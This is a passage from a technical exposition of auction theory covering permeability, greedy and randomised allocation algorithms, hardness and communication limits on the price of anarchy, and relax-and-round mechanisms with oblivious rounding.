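Hartline, Hoy and Taggart use the reciprocal of permeability and call it *competitive efficiency*. A pay-your-bid mechanism has competitive efficiency $1/\gamma$ if its revenue is always at least $1/\gamma$ times the sum of the critical bids in any feasible set. They interpret the critical bids as a measure of how much competition the bidders face, and competitive efficiency as a measure of how much of that competition turns into revenue.

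Hartline and colleagues say that Dütting and Kesselheim's permeability is the same quantity as their own competitive efficiency. They credit their own work with showing that high competitive efficiency is sufficient for good equilibria, and Dütting and Kesselheim with showing that a smoothness proof requires it. The sufficiency result came first, in a 2014 conference paper on auction revenue, which Dütting and Kesselheim cite. Unlike Dütting and Kesselheim, Hartline and colleagues multiply $\gamma$ by a separate factor for the bidders' uncertainty, which is $e/(e-1)$ in Bayes–Nash equilibrium whatever the algorithm. Adjusting the deviation to $\gamma$ gives the smaller bound of $\gamma/(1 - e^{-\gamma})$.

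Hartline and colleagues were interested in revenue, so they adapted the measure to reserve prices, which are minimum bids set by the seller. Suppose one item has a reserve price of 5 and nobody bids that much. Revenue is zero, but every bidder has a critical bid of 5, so no finite $\gamma$ satisfies the definition. This is the right result for welfare, because a bidder with a value of 4 can never get the item, even if nobody else wants it. It is less useful for judging revenue, because the bidder faces a high price but no competition. They therefore leave out a critical bid that comes only from the reserve. With this adjustment, adding reserve prices never lowers a mechanism's competitive efficiency.

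### Randomised algorithms

If an algorithm makes random choices, a bidder no longer has a single critical bid. A higher bid buys a higher chance of winning, and the bidder faces a whole curve of prices. Write $t_i(q)$ for the lowest bid that wins with probability at least $q$, given the other bids. Hartline and colleagues replace the critical bid by the area under this curve,

$$T_i(y_i) = \int_0^{y_i} t_i(q)\,dq,$$

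where $y_i$ is the probability with which bidder $i$ wins in the allocation used for comparison. They then compare the sum of these areas with expected revenue. For a deterministic algorithm, $t_i(q)$ equals $\tau_i$ at every probability above zero, so the area is $\tau_i y_i$ and the original definition returns. If the algorithm chooses at random among several deterministic monotone ones, $T_i(1)$ is the average of bidder $i$'s critical bids under them.

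The welfare bound carries over because the random deviation guarantees $\beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})v_i - \beta\tau_i$ against every critical bid, so it guarantees the same expression with the average critical bid in place of $\tau_i$. Hartline uses a similar averaging step to show that if the inequality holds for every fixed set of bids, it also holds on average when the bids are random.

Hartline and colleagues prove that choosing at random among algorithms gives a permeability no worse than that of the worst one. It can also give a better permeability than every algorithm in the mixture. With two items, one large bidder who wants both, and two small bidders who want one each, greedy by bid and greedy by bid per item both have a permeability of 2, but they reach it on different bids. Greedy by bid reaches it when only the large bidder bids, because each small bidder must match the full bid,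 while greedy by bid per item reaches it when only one small bidder bids, because the large bidder must then offer twice as much.

If a fair coin decides which of the two algorithms to run, the permeability falls to $5/3$. The worst case occurs when the large bidder bids 10, one small bidder bids just over 5 and the other bids zero. Greedy by bid accepts 10, and each small bidder's critical bid is 10. Greedy by bid per item accepts about 5, and the small bidders' critical bids are 5 and 0. On average, critical bids of 12.5 stand against accepted bids of 7.5. (Scoring by the square root of the bundle's size does better still in this auction, at 1.41, without any randomness.)

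The lower bound does not carry over in the same way. A bidder whose value equals its *average* critical bid can still profit, because it sometimes wins at a lower price. In an extreme case, a coin flip gives a single item to one of two bidders regardless of their bids. Each bidder can deviate to zero and earn half its value, so the auction is $(1/2, 0)$-smooth and its price of anarchy is at most 2. But no bid wins for certain, so $t_i(q)$ is infinite for every $q$ above one half, and the permeability computed from these areas is infinite too. Dütting and Kesselheim's characterisation includes randomised mechanisms. For its lower bound to hold in a case like this one, the measure must also count the partial chances of winning that low bids provide.

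## Which algorithms are best by this measure?

For a single-parameter problem, the pay-your-bid auction with the best smoothness bound uses the allocation algorithm with the lowest permeability. In their survey, Roughgarden and colleagues state that a smooth auction with guarantee $c$ exists exactly when some algorithm for the problem has permeability of order $c$. This equivalence does not depend on the algorithm's running time. Dütting and Kesselheim applied the idea to single-minded combinatorial auctions, where the exact optimum is hard to compute, and to choosing non-overlapping time intervals, where it is easy to compute.

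### Why the greedy rule divides by a square root

Lehmann and colleagues considered greedy algorithms that rank bids by $b_i/|S_i|^{\ell}$ and found that $\ell = 1/2$ gives the best worst-case ratio. Two inputs with 100 items show the effect of $\ell$. In the first, a bidder for the whole set wins with a bid of 1, and 100 single-item bidders each bid as much as they can without outranking that bid. In the second, a single-item bidder wins with a bid of 1, and a bidder for the whole set bids as much as it can without outranking that bid. The table compares the losing bids with the winning bid of 1.

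| Exponent $\ell$ | Total of the losing single-item bids | Losing whole-set bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy by bid) | 100 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 1 (greedy by bid per item) | 1 | 100 |

A larger exponent protects small bidders more and large bidders less. The two numbers in each row multiply to 100, so the larger one is smallest when both are 10.

No other input is worse for the square-root rule. To prove this, let $O$ be an optimal set, and assign each bidder in $O$ to the winner whose acceptance first ruled it out. (A bidder in $O$ who wins goes with itself.) Let $O_j$ be the bidders assigned to winner $j$. All of them were still available when the algorithm accepted $j$, so none had a higher score, and $b_i \le b_j\sqrt{|S_i|}/\sqrt{|S_j|}$ for each $i$ in $O_j$. Adding these up and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

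$$\sum_{i \in O_j} b_i \ \le\ \frac{b_j}{\sqrt{|S_j|}} \sum_{i \in O_j} \sqrt{|S_i|} \ \le\ \frac{b_j}{\sqrt{|S_j|}}\,\sqrt{|O_j|}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \in O_j}|S_i|} \ \le\ \sqrt m\; b_j .$$

The last step uses the fact that the bundles in $O_j$ do not overlap. Their sizes therefore add up to at most $m$, and because each bundle contains a different item of $S_j$, there are at most $|S_j|$ of them. Summing over the winners gives the ratio $\sqrt m$.

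If no bundle has more than $d$ items, the sizes in $O_j$ also add up to at most $d|S_j|$, and the same calculation gives a ratio of $d$. The square-root rule therefore achieves the smaller of $d$ and $\sqrt m$ without adjustment. Since greedy algorithms are strongly loser-independent, their permeability is no higher than their ratio.

### Unlimited computing time does not help

A designer with unlimited computing time could find the best set of bids exactly, but that would raise the permeability to $m$. Dütting and Kesselheim proved that greedy mechanisms are optimal for single-minded auctions among all mechanisms, fast or slow. In Hartline's statement of the result, every pay-your-bid mechanism has a permeability of at least a constant times $\sqrt m$.

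For deterministic algorithms, a short argument gives $\sqrt m$ exactly. It applies to any monotone algorithm with a finite permeability $\gamma$, and uses one bidder who wants the whole set and $m$ bidders who each want a single item.

Suppose the whole-set bidder bids 1 and the others bid zero. The whole-set bidder must win, because otherwise the accepted bids would total zero while its critical bid was at least 1, which is impossible for any finite $\gamma$. The accepted bids therefore total 1, so the single-item bidders' critical bids add up to at most $\gamma$, and at least one of them is $\gamma/m$ or less.

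Now let that bidder bid slightly more than its critical bid. It wins, which shuts out the whole-set bidder. The accepted bids have fallen to about $\gamma/m$, but the whole-set bidder's critical bid is still at least 1. Permeability therefore requires

$$1 \ \le\ \gamma\cdot\frac{\gamma}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma \ge \sqrt m .$$

To achieve $\gamma = 5$ with 100 items, an algorithm would have to let some single-item bidder win with a bid just over 0.05. That bid would keep out a whole-set bid of 1, which is almost 20 times as large.

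The square-root rule is therefore the best possible deterministic algorithm by this measure. The argument applies however the algorithm chooses its winners, and finding the best set in this auction is easy, because it only requires comparing one bid with the sum of the others. The limit arises because a deterministic algorithm has to fix how it weighs a large bid against a small one, and any fixed weighting can favor large bids or small bids too much.

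### A harder case for randomised algorithms

A randomised algorithm can avoid the exchange rate by flipping a coin. It ignores the bids and serves the whole-set bidder on heads and all the single-item bidders on tails. The price of anarchy is then at most 2 for any number of items, as with the earlier coin flip for a single item. Proving a limit on randomised algorithms therefore requires an auction in which no such coin flip works.

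One way to build it is to make all the bundles the same size. For example, the rows of a $3 \times 3$ grid divide nine items into three bundles of three. So do the columns, and so do the diagonals in each of the two directions, if they continue from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. Bundles from the same division do not overlap, and any two from different divisions share exactly one item. For every prime number $q$, a grid of $m = q^2$ items has $q + 1$ divisions with the same property, each into $q$ bundles of $q$ items. Each bundle has one bidder who wants it.

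One division is picked at random. Its $q$ bidders each have value 1, and everyone else has value zero. The optimal welfare is $q$. These $q$ bidders currently bid zero. In each of the other divisions, one bidder chosen at random bids 1 and the rest bid zero. Any two bidders who bid 1 conflict, so the revenue is at most 1.

Consider what one of the bidders with a value of 1 could earn by deviating. It would lose money by bidding more than 1, and with any lower bid its chance of winning is no better than with a bid of 1. If it did bid 1, there would be $q + 1$ such bids, one from each division, and at most one of them could win. Nothing in the bids would show which of these bidders had deviated. Averaged over the random choices, the deviator therefore wins with probability at most $1/(q+1)$, and all $q$ deviators together earn less than 1. Smoothness then requires

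$$1 \ >\ \lambda q - \mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\max(1,\mu)}{\lambda} \ \ge\ \frac{\mu + 1}{2\lambda} \ >\ \frac{q}{2} = \frac{\sqrt m}{2}.$$

So when $m$ is the square of a prime, randomisation can improve on the square-root rule by at most a factor of 2. For other values of $m$, the grid leaves out some items, which weakens the limit by only another constant factor.

As in the deterministic argument, the optimisation problem here is easy because every feasible set lies within a single division. An exact algorithm only has to add up the bids in each division and choose the division with the largest total.

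### Choosing non-overlapping intervals

Suppose a seller rents out one machine, and each bidder wants it for a particular interval of time. Two bidders can both win if their intervals do not overlap. Computer scientists call this the independent set problem in an interval graph, where each interval is a node and a link joins any two that overlap.

The exact optimum is easy to find. An algorithm can go through the intervals in order of finishing time. For each interval, it compares the best total so far with the interval's bid plus the best total from intervals that finish before this one starts, and keeps the larger.

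The exact algorithm still makes a poor pay-your-bid auction. A bidder for a long interval that covers $k$ short, non-overlapping ones is like the whole-set bidder in the earlier examples, so the permeability is at least $k$. If a second bidder wants the long interval too, the real loss can also reach a factor of $k$.

If time is divided into slots, this is a single-minded auction in which every bundle consists of consecutive slots. With $k$ slots, the square-root rule therefore has permeability at most $\sqrt k$, where the bundle size is the length of the interval. The argument with one large bidder applies unchanged, so no deterministic algorithm does better.

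Randomised algorithms can do better on intervals, because intervals cannot form the grid construction. In the grid, one bundle can conflict with $q$ non-overlapping bundles of its own size, whereas an interval can conflict with at most two non-overlapping intervals of its own length, one at each end. Dütting and Kesselheim proved that a non-greedy randomised mechanism for this problem is optimal and strictly better than every deterministic one.

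A simple mechanism shows that a gap exists. It sorts the intervals into classes by length: 1 slot, 2 to 3 slots, 4 to 7 slots, and so on. After the bids are in, it draws one class at random, discards the bids from all other classes, and runs greedy by bid on the rest. With $k$ slots there are $K = 1 + \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor$ classes.

Within a class, no interval is twice as long as another. An accepted interval can therefore contain at most one member of a non-overlapping set and overlap one more at each end. It displaces at most three bids from that set, none higher than its own, so greedy by bid has a ratio and a permeability of at most 3. The price of anarchy in each class is then at most $3/(1 - e^{-3}) \approx 3.16$. A bid matters only if the draw selects its class, so this amounts to $K$ separate auctions, each held with probability $1/K$. The best overall welfare is at most the sum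 of the best welfares in the classes, so the price of anarchy is at most $3.16K$.

| Number of slots $k$ | Best possible deterministic permeability, $\sqrt k$ | Number of classes $K$ | Bound for the random class, $3.16K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 14 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 63 |

With 100 slots the square-root rule still has the better bound, but its bound grows like a square root, while the other bound grows only like a logarithm. The calculation does not show that a logarithm is the best randomisation can achieve.

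The random draw wastes welfare even when everyone bids honestly. With a million slots and only one bidder, the mechanism serves that bidder 5% of the time, while any greedy algorithm would always do so. The mechanism has a better worst-case bound, but a seller who expected mostly intervals of similar length would have little reason to adopt it.

### Limits that come from hardness

The limits so far would hold even if P equalled NP, but they apply only to smoothness proofs. Roughgarden (2014), in *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria*, uses the difficulty of the underlying optimisation problem to derive limits on the equilibria themselves, regardless of how one analyses them.

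Suppose it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of auction. In the "high" kind, some allocation has welfare at least $W$. In the "low" kind, no allocation has welfare above $W/\rho$. It is easy to prove that an auction is high by showing one good allocation, but proving that it is low seems to require ruling out every allocation.

If a mechanism had a price of anarchy below $\rho$, every equilibrium in a high auction would have welfare above $W/\rho$. An equilibrium with welfare of at most $W/\rho$ would therefore prove that the auction is low. Every low auction would have such an equilibrium, because some equilibrium always exists and no allocation in a low auction has welfare above $W/\rho$. These equilibria would be short proofs that an auction is low, but complexity theorists believe that statements of this kind have no short proofs in general.

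For this to work, the equilibrium must be short enough to write down and easy to check. An exact mixed equilibrium may involve an enormous number of bids, so Roughgarden uses approximate equilibria, in which no bidder can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by bidding differently. He relies on an earlier result of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, who proved that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each of $n$ players picks uniformly at random from a list of bids whose length grows only with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ and the logarithm of the number of possible bids.

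Checking the equilibrium requires estimating how much each bidder could gain by deviating. The limit therefore covers only mechanisms for which a fast algorithm can compute outcomes and payments and find an approximately best reply to the other bidders. Roughgarden considers this close to a minimal condition for taking the equilibrium seriously, because without it bidders could not efficiently recognise that they were in one. The mechanism must also be able to produce the optimal allocation for some combination of bids.

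Because the check uses random sampling, the theorem assumes that coNP is not contained in MA, which is slightly stronger than assuming NP $\ne$ coNP. MA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast randomised algorithm can check. For single-minded bidders, the theorem implies that no such mechanism has a price of anarchy below order $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Greedy auctions are therefore essentially optimal in this sense too, even compared with mechanisms that use other payment rules.

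### Limits from communication

The same idea works when communication is limited instead of computing time. In this setting, each bidder knows only its own valuation, and the measure is how many bits the bidders must exchange to find a good allocation. If a mechanism had good equilibria, the bidders could receive a description of one, each check privately that it had no better reply, and add up their expected values. This would take few bits, so a lower bound on communication implies a lower bound on the price of anarchy.

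This version needs no unproved assumption and allows unlimited computing time, but it applies only to *simple* mechanisms, where the number of possible bids per bidder grows more slowly than doubly exponentially in $m$. A general valuation assigns a number to each of $2^m$ bundles, so there are doubly exponentially many valuations, too many for bidders in a simple mechanism to report theirs in full. Separate first-price auctions for each item are simple because each bidder submits only $m$ numbers.

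Roughgarden's limits depend on the kind of valuation. In one hard case, $n$ bidders have *subadditive* valuations, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Telling whether the best possible welfare is $2n$ or $n + 1$ then takes a number of bits exponential in $m$. The ratio of these two welfare values approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

| Valuations | Lower limit for every simple mechanism | Best known guarantee in the paper |
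|---|---|---|
| General | order $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ | order $\sqrt m$ |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 |
| Fractionally subadditive | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Diminishing returns | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Separate first-price auctions achieve the guarantees in the last three rows, so no simple mechanism can improve on them in the subadditive and fractionally subadditive cases. With diminishing returns, some simple mechanism may do better. Feige and Vondrák showed how to approximate the optimum slightly better than 1.58 with little communication, so the method used to derive these lower limits cannot raise the limit to 1.58.

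A single-minded bidder can describe its whole valuation by naming one bundle and one number, so communication gives no useful limit and the only obstacle is the computation that follows.

### What each limit assumes

| Origin of the limit | What it restricts | Mechanisms covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability | Bounds that smoothness can prove | Pay-your-bid, single-parameter, any running time | None |
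| Computational hardness | Welfare in approximate equilibria | Any payment rule, if outcomes and good replies are fast to compute | coNP is not contained in MA |
| Communication | Welfare in approximate equilibria | Any payment rule and running time, if bids are much less detailed than valuations | None |

The restriction to approximate equilibria matters little in practice because, as Roughgarden points out, every known technique for bounding the price of anarchy gives almost the same bound for approximate equilibria as for exact ones. A guarantee that disappeared when bidders made tiny mistakes would not be very reassuring anyway.

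A more serious restriction is that equilibria must always exist. Pure Nash equilibria of separate first-price auctions are optimal whenever they exist, however complicated the valuations are. This optimality does not contradict the hardness results, because such equilibria may exist only in auctions where the optimisation problem is easy.

Hardness also cannot explain losses caused by an auction's rules when the underlying problem is easy. Roughgarden gives the example of the generalised second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell advertising slots. Assigning the slots well is easy, so the method is not expected to be relevant, but the auction can have inefficient equilibria. Similarly, the interval auction has a fast exact algorithm, so hardness implies no limit, but no deterministic pay-your-bid auction for a million slots can have a smoothness bound below 1,000.

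For single-minded auctions, the limits from permeability and from computational hardness are both close to $\sqrt m$, but they do not rule out a pay-your-bid auction with unlimited computing time whose equilibria are much better than $\sqrt m$. The hardness result would not apply to such an auction, and the permeability limit would mean only that the proof had to use something other than smoothness.

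## Can algorithms that are not greedy keep their guarantee?

A common alternative to greedy algorithms is to *relax and round*. The algorithm enlarges the set of feasible outcomes until the best one is easy to find, finds it, and then converts it into an outcome that is feasible in the original problem. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) notes that, with rare exceptions, algorithms of this kind cannot be made truthful. In *Algorithms as Mechanisms*, Dütting and colleagues proved that these algorithms can still work well when winners pay their bids, provided that the enlarged problem is itself a smooth auction and the conversion does not depend on the bids.

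### Fractional orders and random rounding

Suppose a seller has $m$ identical units, and bidder $i$ values $k$ of them at $v_{i,k}$. These values need not follow any pattern, so one bidder may want exactly 60 units while another would take either 3 or 80. A bid is now a list of amounts $b_{i,k}$, one for each number of units $k$. Finding the best allocation is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when $m$ can be very large.

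In the relaxation, the seller can fill fractions of orders. Let $y_{i,k}$ be the fraction of an order for $k$ units that bidder $i$ receives. Each bidder's fractions must sum to at most 1, and the total number of units sold, $\sum_{i,k} k\,y_{i,k}$, must be at most $m$. Finding the best fractional allocation is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. Every ordinary allocation is also a fractional one, so the relaxed optimum is at least as high as the true one.

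A random rule turns the fractions back into whole orders. It draws a tentative order for each bidder independently, choosing $k$ units with probability $y_{i,k}/4$ and nothing otherwise. If the tentative orders fit within $m$ units, the rule fills them all. If they do not fit and exactly one is for more than half the units, it fills only that one. Otherwise it sells nothing.

For a bidder who has drawn a tentative order, the other bidders' orders total at most $m/4$ units on average, so with probability at least one half they total no more than $m/2$. In that case the bidder gets its order, because either all the orders fit or its order is the only one for more than half the units. A bidder therefore receives $k$ units with probability at least $y_{i,k}/8$.

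This rounding is *oblivious*, meaning that it uses the relaxed solution $y$ but not the bids that produced it. An oblivious rounding scheme is *$\alpha$-approximate* if its random outcome $x$ satisfies

$$\mathbf{E}[w(x)] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,w(y)$$

for every relaxed solution $y$ and every valuation $w$ that the problem allows. The rule above has $\alpha = 8$. Dütting and colleagues get the same factor from a more general scheme by Bansal, Korula, Nagarajan and Srinivasan.

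The guarantee also holds for each bidder separately. *Oblivious Rounding and the Integrality Gap* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2017) proves this by contradiction. If some bidder got less than its $1/\alpha$ share, we could set everyone else's values to zero. An oblivious scheme would still round $y$ the same way, so the total would fall short of the guarantee.

### From the fractional auction to the real one

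Dütting and colleagues compare the real auction, which rounds a fractional solution with an $\alpha$-approximate oblivious scheme, to a hypothetical auction that sells the fractional solution itself, with each bidder paying its bid for the fractions it receives. They prove that if the hypothetical auction is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth when each bidder deviates to bidding half its value, then the real auction is $(\lambda/\alpha, \mu)$-smooth.

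The proof uses the rounding guarantee twice. Let $u_i'$ and $\text{Rev}'$ be utility and revenue in the fractional auction, and let $y$ be the relaxed solution after bidder $i$ switches to $v_i/2$. In the real auction, the bidder pays half the value of whatever it gets, so its expected utility is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbf{E}[v_i(x)] \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\,v_i(y) \ =\ \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,u_i'(v_i/2,\, b_{-i}).$$

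The inequality is the rounding guarantee for bidder $i$'s own value. Summing over the bidders and using the smoothness of the fractional auction gives

$$\sum_i \mathbf{E}[u_i(v_i/2,\, b_{-i})] \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\text{OPT}(v) - \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\,\text{Rev}'(b).$$

The guarantee is used a second time on the original bids. Rounding preserves at least $1/\alpha$ of their accepted total, so $\text{Rev}'(b) \le \alpha\,\mathbf{E}[\text{Rev}(b)]$. The two factors of $\alpha$ cancel in the revenue term, leaving $\mu$ unchanged. The price of anarchy bound is therefore $\alpha$ times the bound for the fractional auction.

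If the fractional auction is smooth only for some other deviations, the real auction is $(\lambda/(2\alpha), \mu)$-smooth, and the bound doubles. To prove this, we apply the smoothness condition to imaginary bidders whose values are half the real ones. By that condition, there are deviations $b_i''$ that together earn these bidders at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\text{OPT}(v) - \mu\,\text{Rev}'(b)$. It is then enough to show that a real bidder earns at least as much by bidding $v_i/2$ as its imaginary counterpart earns with $b_i''$.

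The real bidder's utility is half its value for what it gets, which is the utility the imaginary bidder would have if it got the same fractions for free. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction selects the same solution but may charge for it, so the imaginary bidder would earn no more by bidding honestly there. Honest bidding is optimal in that auction, so bidding $b_i''$ would earn no more either. A pay-your-bid auction charges at least as much, so the same holds for bidding $b_i''$ there. This argument relies on solving the relaxed problem exactly.

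### A bound for identical units

To apply the theorem to the auction of identical units, let $\bar y$ be the best fractional solution for the true values, and let $s_i$ be the number of units it assigns to bidder $i$, counting fractions of orders. Let $W_{-i}$ be the highest total of the other bidders' current bids that a fractional solution can reach.

When bidder $i$ deviates to half its value, the algorithm could give $i$ its share of $\bar y$ and shrink everyone else's best solution by the factor $1 - s_i/m$. This is feasible, because the others then use at most $m - s_i$ units. The solution that the algorithm actually selects has at least as high a total, and the other bidders contribute at most $W_{-i}$ to it. Bidder $i$'s accepted bid is therefore at least

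$$\tfrac12 v_i(\bar y) - \frac{s_i}{m}\,W_{-i}.$$

This is also a lower bound on the bidder's utility, since the bidder bids half its value. $W_{-i}$ is at most $\text{Rev}'(b)$, and the $s_i$ add up to at most $m$, so summing over the bidders shows that the fractional auction is $(1/2, 1)$-smooth. With $\alpha = 8$, the real auction is $(1/16, 1)$-smooth and its price of anarchy is at most 16.

Dütting and colleagues state a bound of 32. They describe the fractional auction as $(1/2, 1)$-smooth in their introduction, but their proof covers a more general class of problems and gives $\mu = 2$ here. The direct argument for a single limit on supply removes the extra factor.

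An exact algorithm does much worse. In an example from the same paper, $m$ small bidders each value one or more units at 1, and two large bidders each value all $m$ units at 2. The large bidders bid 2 and the small bidders bid zero. This is a pure Nash equilibrium for the same reason as in Hartline's example. Its welfare is 2, which is a factor of $m/2$ below the optimal welfare of $m$.

With 100 units, a small bidder would have to offer more than 2 to displace a large order under the exact algorithm. In the relaxation, taking one unit from a large order gives up only 1% of its bid, or 0.02. A small bidder who offers 0.50 for one unit therefore gets the whole unit in the fractional solution. After rounding, the bidder wins with probability at least 1/8 and earns at least 1/16 on average, so the bad bids are no longer an equilibrium.

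The rounding rule as described would waste a lot if everyone bid honestly. With only one bidder, it would sell nothing three times out of four. The seller can avoid this particular waste by using the relaxed solution without rounding it whenever it contains only whole orders. The modified rule is still oblivious, and the factor of 8 still holds.

### Rounding that depends on the bids

The theorem requires the rounding to be oblivious, meaning that it doesn't use the bids. Without this requirement, the exact algorithm would count as a relax-and-round algorithm, because it could solve the linear program, discard the solution and return the best whole allocation. That allocation's total is at least the expected total from the random rule, so it is at least 1/8 of the relaxed optimum. The theorem would then imply that the exact algorithm has a price of anarchy of at most 16, but its price of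 anarchy with 100 units is at least 50.

The proof fails at its first step, which requires a deviating bidder to keep a share of its own fractional allocation. When the small bidder offers 0.50 for one unit, the relaxed total is 2.48, of which 1.98 comes from the large bidders. The exact algorithm returns a single large order worth 2, or 81% of the relaxed total, and the small bidder gets nothing. The second step does not need obliviousness, because it concerns the total of the same bids that the algorithm is designed to maximise.

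Obliviousness can worsen the approximation, even with unlimited computing time. Feige and colleagues illustrate this with two bidders and four items arranged in a two-by-two square. Each bidder has a private pair of items and needs only one of them to be satisfied. Bidder 1's pair has one item in each row, and bidder 2's pair has one in each column. A fractional solution satisfies both bidders completely by giving bidder 1 half of each row and bidder 2 half of each column.

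The rounding must divide the items without knowing the pairs. For a suitable random choice of pairs, no division satisfies more than $5/3$ bidders on average, although knowing the pairs would always make it possible to satisfy both bidders. Any oblivious rounding of this relaxation therefore has $\alpha \ge 1.2$, and this lower bound rises to about 1.28 with many bidders. An algorithm could avoid the loss here by always choosing an optimal solution without fractions, which exists whenever each bidder needs only one item.

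For other classes of bidders, an oblivious scheme can achieve as good a guarantee as any other, though it may need more computing time. Feige and colleagues proved that if the average of any two allowed valuations is also allowed, the best oblivious scheme matches the *integrality gap*, the worst-case ratio between the relaxed and true optimum. Valuations with diminishing returns and fractionally subadditive valuations meet this condition.

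### Other applications

The table lists the bounds that follow from the stronger form of the theorem. In every row, the bidders deviate to half their value.

| Problem | What the relaxation allows | Smoothness of the relaxed auction | Rounding factor $\alpha$ | Bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | Fractions of orders | (1/2, 1) | 8 | 16 |
| Packing with at most $d$ constraints per option | Fractions of options | (1/2, $d+1$) | $8d$ | $16d(d+1)$ |
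| Maximum travelling salesman | Several separate loops | (1/2, 3) | 2 | 12 |
| Fractionally subadditive bidders | Fractions of bundles | (1/2, 2) | $e/(e-1)$ | $4e/(e-1) \approx 6.33$ |
| Single-source flow, large capacities | Flow split over several paths | (1/2, 1) | $1+\varepsilon$ | $2(1+\varepsilon)$ |

In a *sparse packing program*, each bidder can be served in several ways, and each way uses capacity in at most $d$ constraints. An example is an auction of different items in which nobody wants a bundle of more than $d$ items. The bound grows like $d^2$ because rounding and smoothness each contribute a factor of $d$. Rounding is harder when an order must fit within $d$ constraints, and smoothness is weaker because one bidder's order can displace others in each of them.

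Better rounding would reduce only one of these factors. *Algorithms to Approximate Column-Sparse Packing Problems* (2017) gives a rounding scheme with a factor of about $2d$ for large $d$, but the scheme rounds solutions of a linear program with additional constraints. Using it here would require a new smoothness proof for that program.

The other factor can improve if the algorithm solves the relaxation only approximately. Dütting and colleagues show that their theorem also holds for an approximate solution if suitable payments would make the relaxed algorithm truthful. One example they give is a greedy algorithm for fractional packing. With $n$ bidders and $L$ constraints, its approximation ratio is of order $\log n + \log L$, but $\mu$ falls to 1. Combining it with the $8d$ rounding gives a price of anarchy of order $d(\log n + \log L)$, which is better than $d^2$ when $d$ is much larger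 than the logarithms.

The *maximum travelling salesman problem* asks for the most valuable round trip that visits every city once. In the auction version, each directed link between two cities belongs to a bidder who gains if the trip includes it. The relaxation allows several loops that together visit every city once, and a matching algorithm finds the best such set quickly. The rounding step removes one random link from each loop and joins the remaining paths into a single trip. Every loop has at least two links, so each link is kept with probability at least one half.

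The original algorithm, by Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey, removes the lowest-value link from each loop instead. It has the same worst-case ratio of 2, but in a loop of two links the lower bidder would never win. Random removal makes the rounding oblivious without worsening that ratio.

To prove smoothness, Dütting and colleagues show that forcing a new link into a set of loops requires removing at most three existing links. If they force in each link of another set of loops separately, always starting from the original set, they remove each original link at most three times in total. This gives $\mu = 3$ and a bound of 12. A more elaborate relaxation, based on an algorithm by Paluch, Elbassioni and van Zuylen, has a rounding factor of $3/2$ and lowers the bound to 9.

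For fractionally subadditive bidders, separate first-price auctions have a better bound, 1.58 against 6.33 for the relax-and-round auction. But a bidder in separate auctions has to work out which items to pursue. In the relax-and-round auction, bidders report a value for every bundle and can bid half their true value on each. Dütting and colleagues also prove a bound of order $k^2$ for a wider class of valuations, in which groups of up to $k$ items can be worth more together than separately.

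In the flow problem, each bidder wants to send a known amount of traffic from a common source to its own destination along one path. The relaxation lets the traffic split, and a greedy algorithm that ranks bidders by bid per unit of traffic then finds the optimum. Rounding chooses one path at random for each bidder. If every link's capacity exceeds the largest demand by a logarithmic factor, the random loads stay close to their averages and rounding loses almost nothing. Without splitting, greedy selection can lose a factor of order $\sqrt{|E|}$ in a network with $|E|$ links, and exact selection can lose a factor of $m/2$ with $m + 2$ bidders, even on a single link.

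### Richer preferences but no converse

Permeability applies when each bidder has one private number. The relax-and-round theorem also covers bidders with a different value for every quantity or bundle. Because each deviation depends only on the bidder's own values, the bounds hold for coarse correlated equilibria and for Bayes–Nash equilibria, even with correlated values. Dütting and colleagues point out that the bounds also hold outside equilibrium, as long as no bidder would have done better over many rounds by always bidding half its value.

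The theorem also extends to other payment rules, as long as no bidder overbids or pays more than its bid. The bound then becomes $(1+\mu)\alpha/\lambda$, which is 32 for identical units.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but, unlike permeability, not necessary. An auction may still perform well if its relaxation is not smooth or its rounding depends on the bids. For example, a seller of one item could pretend to have two, select the two highest bidders and then give the item to the higher bidder. The last step depends on the bids, so the theorem does not apply, but the result is the ordinary first-price auction, whose bound is 1.58.

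In the flow and travelling salesman auctions, each bidder has only one private number, so permeability still determines the best bound that smoothness can prove. Dütting and colleagues had no such measure for bidders with richer preferences and left finding one to future work.

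## Does the guarantee survive when several mechanisms run together?

Bidders on a large online marketplace may face many sellers at once, each running its own auction. No central auctioneer collects bids on combinations of items from different sellers, so no algorithm chooses the allocation for the whole market. Syrgkanis and Tardos looked for a property that each seller can ensure independently and that guarantees high welfare across the market.

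Mechanisms that are truthful on their own may not be truthful when run together. Suppose two sellers each offer one item in a second-price auction, and a bidder wants only one item and values either at 10. If the highest competing bid in each auction is 6, a bidder who honestly bids 10 in both wins both items and pays 12, a loss of 2. Smoothness carries over much better, under a condition on how bidders value outcomes from different mechanisms.

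### Values across mechanisms

Suppose there are $m$ mechanisms, and bidder $i$ receives the outcome $x_i^j$ from mechanism $j$. Its utility is its value $v_i(x_i)$ for the whole list of outcomes, minus everything it pays. The valuation is *XOS across mechanisms* if it is the maximum of several additive functions:

$$v_i(x_i) = \max_{\ell} \sum_{j} v_{ij}^{\ell}(x_i^j).$$

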